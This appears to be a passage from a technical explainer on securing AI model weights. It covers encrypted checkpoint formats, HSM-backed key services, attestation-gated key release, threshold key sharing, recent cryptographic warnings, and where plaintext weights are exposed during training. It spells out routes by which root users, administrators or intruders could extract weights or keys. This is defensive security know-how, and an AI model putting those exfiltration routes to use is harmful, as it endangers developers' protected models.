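3. It checks the rules for the local machine, which may require a particular device or an attestation report (a signed hardware report of which device and software are running).
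4. If a remote key service holds the master key, the loader sends it the header and any measurements of the machine. The service verifies the header, applies its own rules and returns the master key.
5. When the program first uses a tensor, the loader decrypts it and keeps the plaintext in memory for later use.

The threat model is an attacker who can copy and analyse the complete file but has none of the keys. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy, and leave out of scope how to protect it and how to distribute keys. Within those limits, the format should stop a thief with a stolen backup, a storage administrator or another tenant from reading the weights. It doesn't stop someone with root on the host where the loader runs, who can take the master key or the decrypted tensors from memory. That person could also change the loader to skip the local rules in step 3, so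 the key service's rules are the ones to rely on.

A job that receives the master key can read the whole model, even though each tensor has its own key, because the master key unwraps every data key in the file. The header is also readable without a key, and it reveals much of the model's architecture.

The first two steps create a risk for a cluster where untrusted people can write to checkpoint folders. An attacker could replace an encrypted file with an ordinary Safetensors file containing altered weights, and the loader would accept it. The attacker could also sign a new header and direct the loader to their own signing key. A cluster can prevent both attacks by refusing unencrypted files and accepting signing keys only from a list kept elsewhere.

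Zhu and colleagues measured the overhead with six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on one server. The files hardly grew, with the largest gaining 178 KB. Saving took about 62 percent longer on average, and saving the largest model to a file with PyTorch, a common AI library, took 150 seconds instead of 77. Loading slowed down more, with the largest model taking 108 seconds instead of 21 in Hugging Face's Transformers software, and 112 seconds instead of 8 in vLLM, another program for running models. Once the models were loaded, inference ran at nearly the same speed as without encryption, because the accelerators were computing on plaintext.

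The encryption itself accounts for little of this delay. Saving one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.21 seconds longer with encryption. Of that, 0.17 seconds went to copying data within memory and 0.05 to encrypting it. During loading, decryption took 0.06 of 0.41 seconds. Zhu and colleagues plan to remove some of the copying.

The unencrypted baseline was also unusually fast. In one test, the largest model loaded in under 2 seconds, presumably because the file was already in memory. The server's hard disk would have needed several minutes to read it. Encryption should account for a smaller share of the loading time when a host reads from slower storage.

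CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a tenth of them added about 5 percent to the time needed to save the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only proprietary or fine-tuned parts, and cite research in which a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of a model's performance. But their test encrypted tensors picked at random, and they did not examine whether a thief could repair a partly encrypted model. A company protecting a model it trained from scratch has little reason to take that risk.

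### How long it takes to encrypt a checkpoint

The measurement for the 300 MiB tensor implies an encryption rate of about 6.8 GB per second. At that rate, a 14 TB checkpoint would take about 2,060 seconds, or roughly 2 seconds if 1,000 hosts shared the work equally. Including the prototype's memory copies lowers the rate to about 1.5 GB per second and raises the time across 1,000 hosts to nearly 10 seconds. Zhu and colleagues do not state how many processor cores they used. If one core encrypted only 2 GB per second, the checkpoint would take 7,000 core-seconds, or 7 seconds with one core on each of the 1,000 hosts.

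These figures assume that every host has a spare core and enough memory bandwidth, so an operator should check them on a real training job. Still, a few seconds per save is a small delay. *SED Enhancements in Storage Scale System 7.0.0.0* (Lankisetti, 2026), a post on IBM's user community site, describes the performance overhead of self-encrypting drives as "minimal", though this is a vendor's description of its own product.

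### The designs side by side

The table compares block-level encryption on the storage servers, encryption by the file system on each host, and authenticated encryption by the program that saves the checkpoint. The first six rows list the six kinds of people who might take the weights.

| | Block-level, on storage servers | File system on each host | Program that saves the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
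| Someone who takes a drive or backup | Drive unreadable; ordinary backups are plaintext | Drive unreadable; backups made with the key are plaintext | Both unreadable |
| Storage administrator | Reads everything | Sees ciphertext, sizes and times; can delete or restore old files | Same, plus file names and any readable header |
| Other user or tenant | Only file permissions stand in the way | Needs the key, except on a host where the files are unlocked | Needs the key on every host |
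| Root on a host | Reads whatever the host can request | Reads files whose keys are in use there | Reads keys and weights in the memory of running jobs |
| Researcher whose jobs load the weights | Reads plaintext | Reads plaintext | Reads plaintext |
| Key custodian | Can unlock volumes, but needs access to the drives | Can unlock files, but needs the ciphertext | Can unlock files, but needs the ciphertext |
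| Key granularity | Usually one key per volume | One key per file, under a key for a directory or tenant | One key per file or tensor |
| Revocation | Requires re-encrypting the volume if the key has leaked | Remove the master or wrapping key from hosts and clear their caches | Stop releasing the wrapping key |
| Tamper detection | None with XTS-AES | None with fscrypt | Yes, but old checkpoints need a separate check |
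| Backups | Need encrypting again | May need the key and encrypting again | Stay encrypted |
| Partial reads | Any sector | Any block, usually 4 KiB | Any chunk; in CryptoTensors, a whole tensor |
| Compression | Works normally above the encryption | Must happen on the host, before encryption | Must happen in the program, before encryption |
| Speed | Little overhead with self-encrypting drives | Uses host processors; no direct I/O in Lustre | Seconds per save if many hosts share the work; slow loading in the CryptoTensors prototype |
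| Administrative burden | Low | Medium: keys and rules for every host | High: every program that reads weights needs changes and keys |

File-level encryption makes it easier to revoke access, but deleting a key is not enough. According to IBM's *Secure deletion* page, a Storage Scale administrator creates a new wrapping key, uses it to rewrap the data keys of every file worth keeping, and deletes the old wrapping key. The administrator must then clear the old key from the cache of every machine that ever used it. After that, files whose data keys only the old key could unwrap are unreadable.

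Caches can undermine key revocation. Buisson (2018) compared ways of adding encryption on top of Lustre and noted that ext4's built-in encryption left decrypted files in the cache after revocation. Revocation also doesn't protect plaintext that someone has already copied, or ciphertext that someone saved along with its data key.

Deleting keys can also destroy data the organisation wanted to keep. IBM's *Encryption and snapshots* page warns that a snapshot of an encrypted file depends on the file's wrapping keys remaining available. A company that keeps old checkpoints for years has to keep their keys just as long.

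### When file-level encryption is stronger

Apache's documentation for Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets, says disk-level encryption "only really protects against physical theft". Whether file-level encryption is stronger in a running cluster depends on who decides which users get the key.

Suppose someone mistakenly makes a checkpoint folder readable by every account. If the file system decrypts files for anyone with read permission, the mistake exposes the weights, even if each file has its own key. But if a separate key service still denies keys to other teams' machines, those machines can read only ciphertext, and an attacker would need a second mistake to get the weights.

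*GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants*, a worked example for Storage Scale, demonstrates this. Two tenants' clusters share a file system, and each tenant has its own folder and key. The example deliberately gives the second tenant access to the first tenant's folder. The second tenant can list a file there and see its size, but cannot read it because the tenant's cluster cannot get the first tenant's key.

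The separate key is especially important here because the tenants' own machines enforce the ordinary access restrictions, and a rogue machine could ignore them. The demonstration confirms that the mechanism works, but it used one tiny file, so it doesn't show how well the mechanism would work on a large training cluster. According to the page, IBM also may not support machines that lack some of the keys.

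File-level encryption loses this advantage once fscrypt has unlocked the files on a host, because only file permissions then protect them from other users. Operators can reduce the risk by reserving the host for one team while that team's keys are loaded. Encryption by the training program protects the files better, because other users can still read only ciphertext and the plaintext exists only in the job's memory. Neither approach stops someone with root on that host.

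The administrator who sets the file permissions must not also be able to authorise machines to receive keys, because someone who can do both can still read every checkpoint.

### When to use both

Encrypting the drives as well as the files is usually worthwhile, because file-level encryption misses stray copies and temporary files it wasn't set up to cover. The fscrypt tool's documentation recommends a similar combination for ordinary computers, with dm-crypt on the whole file system and fscrypt on each user's home directory.

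Storage Scale can cache files on a host's local drive for faster reading, and administrators can allow it to store encrypted files there as plaintext. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* page warns them to protect this plaintext, for example with a drive that encrypts its own contents. But Storage Scale doesn't manage that drive's key, so deleting a file's wrapping key may leave a readable copy in the cache. The administrator has to erase the cache drive separately.

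For a shared cluster, a reasonable design is to encrypt every drive and have the training program encrypt the checkpoints, with separate wrapping keys for each model. This design also detects tampering, and it suits organisations that rent their storage or do not want backup staff to see the weights. If changing the training software is impractical, encryption in the host's file system still keeps plaintext from the storage servers, as long as teams do not share unlocked hosts.

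File-level encryption is less useful in a cluster that serves a single team if every member may load the weights and the storage administrators also have root on the hosts. Separate keys would restrict almost nobody there, and losing one could make a checkpoint permanently unreadable. Drive encryption may be enough for such a team until different people administer the storage and the hosts.

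## Who should hold the keys, and how does a job get one?

When the training program encrypts its checkpoints, a thief who copies the files also needs a key to read them. That helps only if the key is harder to steal than the files. A 32-byte key that researchers keep in a shared folder is easier to steal, because it fits in an email. Asking someone to type in the key for every job would be safer but hardly practical, because a large training run can crash every three hours, day and night, and has to reload a checkpoint each time.

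A key service avoids both problems. It is a separate system that keeps keys in protected hardware and lets approved jobs use them automatically. People still decide which jobs qualify and when to delete a key, but those decisions are rare enough to wait for a second person's approval.

### Encrypting the key with another key

Key services commonly rely on envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key belongs in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not release them. Saving one shard of a checkpoint works like this:

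1. The training process generates a random data key of 32 bytes and encrypts the shard with it, for example with AES-GCM.
2. It sends the data key over an encrypted connection to the key service, which passes it to the HSM.
3. The HSM encrypts the data key with the wrapping key and returns the result, the wrapped key.
4. The process stores the wrapped key beside the shard, along with the name of the wrapping key, and erases the data key from its memory.

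To load the shard, a process sends the wrapped key to the key service. If the request passes the service's checks, the HSM decrypts the data key, and the service returns it to the process, which uses it to decrypt the shard. The 14 TB checkpoint never passes through the HSM because that would be far too slow. The wrapped key is useless without the HSM, so backups can safely include it.

If the wrapping key stays in an HSM, a job gets only the data keys it requests. In CryptoTensors, by contrast, a job receives the master key and can keep using it without another request.

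If each of 8,000 shards has its own data key, every restart requires 8,000 requests to the key service. The HSM can instead wrap one key per checkpoint, which in turn wraps the shards' keys. With 1,000 hosts and a crash every three hours, the service then handles about 8,000 requests a day. But a single compromised host could decrypt the whole checkpoint, whereas with separate requests the service could limit each host to the shards it needs.

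An HSM prevents people from copying the wrapping key, but not from misusing it. An attacker whose requests the key service accepts can send it wrapped data keys and get them back unwrapped. This is still better than having the wrapping key stolen, because the requests leave a record and the organisation can cut off the attacker's access. With a copy of the wrapping key, the attacker could decrypt any stolen checkpoint that depends on it, in private and at any time.

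Outsiders may also want evidence that a key is inside an HSM. *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation of Hardware Security Modules* (Fiset, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format for signed evidence about an HSM and the keys in it. The HSM's owner could show this evidence to a remote operator or auditor.

### One job, from submission to decryption

Suppose a researcher wants to continue training the 2 TB model. A well-designed cluster could handle the job as follows:

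1. The researcher logs in and submits the job. The scheduler checks that this person may run jobs for the project.
2. The scheduler chooses 1,000 hosts and starts an approved container image on each. An image is a package containing a program and the software it needs.
3. An identity service gives the job's process on each host a certificate that expires after an hour. The certificate lists the project, job number, host and image, and only the process has the private key that goes with it.
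4. The process reads the wrapped keys from the checkpoint folder and connects to the key service. It uses its private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it.
5. The key service checks who issued the certificate and whether it has expired. It then looks for a rule that allows this project, running this image on these hosts, to use the model's wrapping key.
6. The HSM decrypts the data keys, and the service returns them. The process decrypts its shards and copies the plaintext weights to the accelerators.

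The researcher never handles a key, and the key service rejects the researcher's password, so someone who phishes that password cannot use it to download the keys to a laptop.

They could submit a job, though. If the rule specified only the project, that job could run a program that prints the data keys or writes the plaintext weights to another folder. An honest researcher's access would create the same risk. So the rule also has to specify the program, and someone other than the researcher has to approve it.

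*Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* (Gururaj, 2025) describes a system of this kind sold by Fortanix, a security company. One product checks the workload's identity, region and tenant, then issues a short-lived certificate. A second product accepts only certificates from the first and releases keys into the workload's isolated memory. Gururaj gives no test results.

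The Fortanix system logs every certificate and key release with a timestamp. For a training cluster, a useful log entry would also record the job, the researcher who submitted it, the host, the image, the wrapping key and any refusal. A security team could then notice a job that opens five old checkpoints when a restart needs only the latest. The log should go to a system where the key service's administrators cannot edit it.

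However, the key service's log doesn't record what the job does with the plaintext after it receives its keys. If the job keeps a data key, it can decrypt the same shard again without creating another entry.

On an ordinary host, someone with root access can still copy keys from the job's memory. They may also be able to run a modified program under the approved image's name, because the identity service relies on the host's software to report what is running.

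### Releasing keys only to approved software

Attestation lets the key service check what software is running without relying on the host's administrator. As the software starts, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor then signs a report of the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Attestation is normally used with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the machine that hides the job's memory from the administrator.

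In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for attestation-gated keys called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for AI developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machines meet them. The same exchange could protect a developer's weights from the people who run a shared cluster. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works:

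1. The workload asks a key broker for a challenge, which it can use only once.
2. The processor and, if the conditions require it, the accelerator produce signed evidence. This ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and a transport key for this particular launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the evidence is fresh.
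4. If everything matches, the broker seals the decryption key, so that only this workload can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The challenge stops an attacker from recording a valid report, changing the software and then presenting the old report. The transport key stops an attacker from forwarding an uncompromised machine's report and having the decryption key sent to another machine. The signed evidence covers the transport key, so the attacker can't substitute their own.

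OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All of them pass, but they check only the logic of the protocol. They use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration is also artificial, running the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder instead of a real key.

OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator, and on separate AMD and Intel servers. This is better evidence, but it comes from the company itself, and the tests were much smaller than a training job on 1,000 hosts. The company also found that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps others check that the software matches its source code, but it does not verify the hardware. If someone has extracted a chip's signing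 key, the broker cannot tell a forged report from a genuine one.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes a similar exchange with an additional safeguard. The broker compares the attestation results with its own list of accepted values. It doesn't store the decryption key, so it must then request the key from a separate key manager, which applies its own policy before releasing it. If different people run the two systems, an administrator who loosens the broker's rules still cannot get the key alone.

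Knoll works for Intel, and the example uses Intel's attestation service and broker to protect a model that analyses sample health data. The example covers inference, not training. Its setup files contain passwords in plaintext to keep the demonstration simple, and Bartock and colleagues warn operators of real systems not to leave them there. A thief who found an administrator's password in such a file might not need to defeat the attestation.

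The measurements in their design describe the machine's initial state, including its firmware, operating system and application code. A match shows that the machine started approved software, but it doesn't show that the software is safe. If an approved image runs any script a researcher gives it, and the measurements don't include the script, a malicious script will get the key. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can also get the key by approving a program that leaks it.

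### Who controls the key service

The administrators of the key service should not also run the storage or the hosts. In a rented cluster, the cloud provider often runs all three, so the customer has to trust the provider to keep those roles apart. If the customer runs the key service, or hires a different company to do it, the provider's storage staff can't approve their own access, but the customer then has to make sure the service stays up day and night.

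The most sensitive changes should require two-person approval, in which one administrator proposes a change and the service waits until another approves it from a separate account. This rule should cover changes to the approved programs, exports of a wrapping key and deletions. It fails if one person controls both accounts, or can create a new account and use it to approve the change. Emergency "break glass" access, which worried RAND's interviewees, can also bypass it.

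Two-person approval depends on software that enforces it. Threshold sharing depends on mathematics instead, because it divides a key so that no custodian has enough information to reconstruct it alone. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. To let any three of five custodians recover the secret number 42, for example, a computer picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and builds this formula:

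    f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x²   (mod 97)

"Mod 97" means dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Each custodian receives the value of f for their own number:

| Custodian (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, f(x) | 65 | 7 | 62 | 36 | 26 |

The computer then erases the formula. Its curve is a parabola, and three points are enough to determine a parabola, so any three custodians can work out the value at x = 0, which is the secret. They multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is taking part, and add up the results:

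    Custodians 1, 2 and 3:   3·65 − 3·7 + 1·62 = 236,    and 236 mod 97 = 42
    Custodians 2, 3 and 4:   6·7 − 8·62 + 3·36 = −346,   and −346 mod 97 = 42

Custodian i's multiplier is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two custodians j. If custodian 1 works with custodians 2 and 3, its multiplier is 2/1 × 3/2 = 3.

Two custodians together learn nothing about the secret. Custodians 1 and 2 can compute 3·65 − 3·7 = 174, which is 77 mod 97, so they know the secret is 77 plus custodian 3's share, mod 97. But that share could be any number from 0 to 96, so the secret could be too. A real system replaces 97 with a prime larger than any 32-byte key, and each share is about as long as the key.

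The scheme also protects against accidents. If each custodian has a 5 percent chance of losing their share, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that at least three of the five lose theirs, which would make the key unrecoverable. This assumes the losses are independent, which would not be true if all five custodians kept their shares in the same safe.

To use the key, however, the custodians have to combine three shares, and the machine they do this on then holds the whole key. If that machine is a laptop, its owner or malware on it can copy the key and use it without the shares. Custodians should therefore enter their shares directly into an HSM, which can reconstruct the key internally.

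Even then, the HSM needs the whole wrapping key to serve jobs, and operators cannot call in three people for every crash at night. Threshold sharing mostly protects the wrapping key in backup or while an operator is starting the key service. For some algorithms, several devices can each do part of the decryption without ever assembling the wrapping key. An attacker then can't steal the whole wrapping key from any one device, but the job still holds the whole data key in memory.

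### Changing keys and cutting off access

Organisations replace their keys routinely and after a suspected leak. Rotating a wrapping key takes little computation because the HSM only decrypts each data key with the old wrapping key and encrypts it with the new one, leaving the checkpoint unchanged. The 8,000 wrapped keys of a 14 TB checkpoint total less than a megabyte.

If a data key has leaked, rotating the wrapping key doesn't help, because the leaked key still decrypts the checkpoint. The organisation has to re-encrypt the affected shards with new data keys and delete the old versions, including those in backups. The same applies if someone obtained both the old wrapping key and the wrapped data keys. Re-encryption doesn't protect the weights from anyone who has already copied the old ciphertext.

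Revoking access means refusing future requests for keys. According to Help Net Security, the Weight Custody Manifest lets the developer do this if conditions change. But a job that is already running has its data keys and the plaintext weights in memory, so an administrator also has to stop the job. Revocation has no effect on plaintext that someone has already copied elsewhere. Gururaj claims that released keys cannot be reused outside the approved environment, but this is true only while the isolation holds and the approved software doesn't leak the keys.

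Short-lived permissions limit how long a job can keep using its keys after revocation, but they also make training more dependent on the key service. If the service fails and the hosts have not kept their data keys, the next crash will stop training until somebody repairs the service. Letting hosts store data keys for a day avoids the interruption, but it also lets an attacker with root access steal a day's worth of keys.

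### Destroying a key, and losing one

Deleting a wrapping key is a quick way to erase a model. Every copy of the ciphertext becomes unreadable at once, including forgotten checkpoints and backups in another building, as long as nobody can recover the data keys in some other way. Giving each checkpoint its own wrapping key makes it easier to erase one and keep the others. Without separate keys, administrators first have to rewrap the other checkpoints' keys, as in Storage Scale.

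The deletion must cover the HSM's backups, enough of the custodians' shares to make recovery impossible, and any data keys in a host's memory. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The ciphertext also remains, and someone may be able to decrypt it years later if the wrapping algorithm proves weak.

Losing the key makes the weights unreadable, just as deleting it does. A failed HSM or a mistaken command can therefore destroy a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A disgruntled key custodian could destroy the model by deleting the key, without any access to the storage, and an intruder could threaten to do the same for ransom.

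An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping a second HSM in another building and dividing an offline backup of the key among custodians. Deleting a key should require two people and take effect only after a waiting period, during which the key is disabled but recoverable. Administrators should also practise recovery by decrypting an old checkpoint with only the backup key. If a training job is still running when the key is lost, it can save the plaintext weights in its memory under a new key, but a finished model that no machine is running can't be recovered this way.

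### What the December 2026 warnings concern

A thief who has ciphertext but no key can keep it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets encryption rules for classified US systems, warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. It called new discoveries by AI companies, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a joint statement with two other government offices, it added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

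Protothema reported that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their own statement on December 5, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms.

The available evidence points to public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. AES is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did not know the details but assumes that well-resourced states might now be able to break such a system.

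The most specific report comes from NBC News. According to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, an unnamed source told NBC that the research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break P-256 and Curve25519, two elliptic curves that computers use to agree on keys and sign data. The source said RSA, the other common public-key method, was unaffected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

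After a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that RSA was affected too. He may have been cautious, since the NSA's guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, according to Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. Google and Mozilla are abandoning website certificates that use P-256, but Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, saw no sign in their decisions that anyone could break P-256 in practice (*Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026)). The two 256-bit curves are the most likely targets, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

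None of these accounts suggests a weakness in AES. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced a better attack on a simplified form of AES. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the attack applies to a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling. Full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has fourteen, and the result affects no system in use.

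Quantum computers also threaten AES much less than people often assume. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, could find one key among 256 in about 16 steps instead of up to 256. In an interview that SoylentNews reposted, Valsorda explained that this advantage shrinks when several machines share the work. Four machines would each search 64 keys in 8 steps, for a total of 32 steps, twice as many as one machine needs. Finding an AES-128 key within a few years would require so many machines that he considers it out of reach.

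### What this means for stolen weights

Whether a stolen checkpoint could become readable therefore depends less on how the training program encrypted the weights than on how the organisation wrapped and delivered the data key:

| Use of cryptography | Usual type | What a thief could do if the algorithm failed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting weights with a data key | AES | Decrypt the stolen weights directly |
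| Wrapping the data key inside an HSM | AES | Recover the data key from the stolen files |
| Wrapping the data key with a public key | RSA or elliptic curves | Recover the data key from the stolen files |
| Sending the data key to a job | RSA or elliptic curves | Recover the data key from recorded network traffic |
| Signing certificates and attestation reports | RSA or elliptic curves | Forge new ones while systems still accept the algorithm |

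Wrapping with a public key lets a job save checkpoints without contacting the key service or being able to read old ones. But the wrapped key is stored beside the shard, so someone who copies the folder can decrypt the shard if the public-key method is broken. Rotating the wrapping key afterwards doesn't change the stolen copy. An AES wrapping key in an HSM avoids this risk, so it is the better choice for checkpoints.

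Sending the key to a job is harder without public-key cryptography, because a newly started job usually shares no secret with the key service. In Bartock and colleagues' example, the workload creates an RSA key pair and the broker uses the public key to protect its reply. An attacker would need a recording of that reply as well as the encrypted model. A storage administrator probably doesn't have one, but an intruder on the cluster's network might.

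The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic said the newly found weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They plan to move their systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, but did not say how they protect the keys to their model weights.

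Anthropic had separately announced an attack on the mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on November 30. According to the announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the attack requires a quantum computer and beats existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still rates both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available, though it has less long-term confidence in their foundations. A group of more than 20 outside cryptographers recommended continuing the change and combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them.

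One such combination, of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, is already common on the web. Mozilla reports that post-quantum encryption protects 52 percent of the secure connections that Firefox starts. A key service could use the same method to send data keys with little overhead, since each host needs only one exchange per connection.

If a thief needs ten years to decrypt a stolen frontier model, it will probably have little commercial value by then, but a model decrypted next year could still be close to the best available. A model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons could remain dangerous for longer. Organisations should therefore replace any vulnerable public-key wrapping on their newest and most capable models first, before anyone copies the files.

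## Why does training need plaintext weights, and where are they exposed?

Training needs plaintext weights because accelerators must multiply the weights and then update them, which they can't do with ordinary ciphertext. A key service decides which jobs get keys. An approved job decrypts the model and works on plaintext until it stops, and a large training run can last weeks.

### One training step

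Training repeats the same short procedure a very large number of times. Take a model with a single weight, w = 0.5, that should learn to turn the input 3 into the output 2:

1. The accelerator multiplies the input by the weight and gets 1.5. This is the forward pass.
2. It measures the error, called the loss, for example as half the squared difference: ½ × (1.5 − 2)² = 0.125.
3. It computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Here the gradient is (1.5 − 2) × 3 = −1.5, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the loss. This is the backward pass.
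4. The optimizer uses the gradient to change the weight.

A common optimizer for large language models is Adam, which makes these calculations for every weight:

    m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g
    v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²
    w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

- g is the gradient.
- m and v, called moments, are running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both start at 0.
- m̂ and v̂ are the same averages, corrected for that start. At step t, Adam divides m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t.
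- η is the learning rate, here 0.001.
- ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In the first step, m̂ is −1.5 and v̂ is 2.25, whose square root is 1.5. The weight therefore grows by 0.001, to 0.501.

A real model has many layers, each with large matrices of weights. The forward pass multiplies by these weights, and the backward pass multiplies by them again to carry the error from each layer to the one before it. Each training step ends by overwriting the weights.

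### Why ciphertext gives the wrong answer

In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, 0.5 is 0011111100000000. AES-GCM encrypts these bits by XORing them with part of its keystream. If that part were 1010011001011101, the ciphertext would be 1001100101011101, which an accelerator would read as about −1.1 × 10⁻²³. Multiplying that by 3 and decrypting the result with the same keystream gives 0.015 instead of 1.5.

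Training cannot multiply by an encrypted weight, because a good cipher hides the weight's sign and size. The same problem prevents updates, because adding 0.001 to the ciphertext does not add 0.001 to the weight.

Every training step needs every layer, so even if the job decrypted one layer at a time and erased it after use, the whole model would still pass through the accelerators in plaintext within seconds. The decryption key would also have to stay on the machine. Some hardware can encrypt memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, which reduces the exposure, but the arithmetic still uses plaintext.

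### Sixteen bytes per weight

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for the updates, because 16-bit rounding can erase small updates. In the single-weight model, the next bfloat16 value above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so the first update, to 0.501, would round back to 0.5. A 32-bit copy keeps the 0.501 and reaches 0.502 after a second step, which is just enough for the 16-bit weight to round up to 0.5039.

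For the model with one trillion weights, the totals are:

| Data | Bytes per weight | Total | Saved in a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | Yes |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB | No |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
| First Adam moment | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
| Second Adam moment | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
| All data | 16 | 16 TB | 14 TB |

Checkpoints leave out the gradients because the next step computes new ones. This gives the 14 bytes per parameter that Han and colleagues count.

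A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the gradients or the moments. Either the 16-bit weights or the 32-bit copy is enough, so a training job holds at least two usable copies of the model.

The 16 TB would fill 200 accelerators with 80 GB each, not counting intermediate results. Developers use many more because they train several replicas of the model at once, each on different data. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 hosts with eight accelerators each, and each replica occupies 50 hosts. The cluster then runs 20 replicas, and someone with root access to the 50 hosts of any one replica, 5 percent of the cluster, can read the complete model.

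### Where the plaintext appears

A training program can keep plaintext weights out of shared storage by encrypting its own checkpoints, but once a job starts, the weights still appear in plaintext in several other places.

**Host memory and file cache.** The program decrypts each shard in the host's memory. If the file system does the encryption instead, its cache also contains plaintext. For example, IBM says Storage Scale keeps unencrypted data from encrypted files in memory.

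**Transfer buffers.** The host usually copies data into a temporary area of memory before sending it to an accelerator. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025) calls this a bounce buffer. Part of the model may stay in the buffer unless the software clears it after use.

All 16 TB stay in accelerator memory while the job runs. Someone with root access to the host can copy them with the accelerators' control software or a debugging tool.

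**Links between accelerators.** Accelerators in the same rack exchange intermediate results and, in some arrangements, weights. Tapping these links takes physical access and special equipment, so the memory at either end is an easier target.

**The cluster network.** Guo and Tomlinson list gradients, parameter updates and checkpoints among the traffic between hosts. Much of this traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The data may therefore bypass security software that runs on the processor.

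In one common arrangement, each accelerator updates a small part of the weights and sends the new values to the others. The entire 2 TB model may then cross the network in every step. A spy would have to record traffic at many points at once to capture the whole model, but a network administrator may be able to do this by configuring the switches to copy the traffic. Gradients alone are less useful, although someone with an old checkpoint and every later gradient could recompute the current weights.

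**Temporary checkpoints.** Systems that save a checkpoint to nearby memory first may not encrypt it until they send it to shared storage. In Han and colleagues' design, one of these copies goes to a neighbouring machine, so root access to one host could expose another host's shards as well as its own. Some systems also save checkpoints to the host's local drive, where they may remain after the job ends.

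**Crash dumps.** When a program crashes, the operating system can write the contents of its memory to a file so that engineers can find the fault. Debugging tools can do the same for accelerator memory. A dump from a training job may contain weights and data keys, and it is unencrypted by default. Engineers may also copy it to shared storage or send it to a supplier. Guo and Tomlinson expect hardware failures daily and sometimes hourly in the largest AI data centres, so a cluster that saves dumps automatically could accumulate many.

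The table shows who can read the weights in each place:

| Place | In normal operation | After a mistake or a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory and file cache | Root on the host; the researcher, through the job | Another user of the same host |
| Transfer buffers | Root on the host; the researcher, through the job | Another user, if the software does not clear them |
| Accelerator memory | Root on the host; the researcher, through the job | The next tenant, if nobody clears the memory |
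| Links between accelerators | Root at either end; the researcher, through the job | Someone with physical access |
| Cluster network | Root at either end; the researcher, through the job | Another tenant, if the network does not separate them |
| Temporary checkpoints | Root on any host that has a copy; the researcher | Someone who takes an unencrypted local drive |
| Crash dumps | Root on the host; usually the researcher; the storage administrator, if the dump is in shared storage | Another user, if permissions are too loose; someone who takes an unencrypted drive or backup |

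The key custodian's role gives no direct access to the weights in any of these places, because reading plaintext requires access to the machine, not a key. The storage administrator is listed only for crash dumps, but could also read temporary checkpoints if the job wrote them unencrypted to shared storage.

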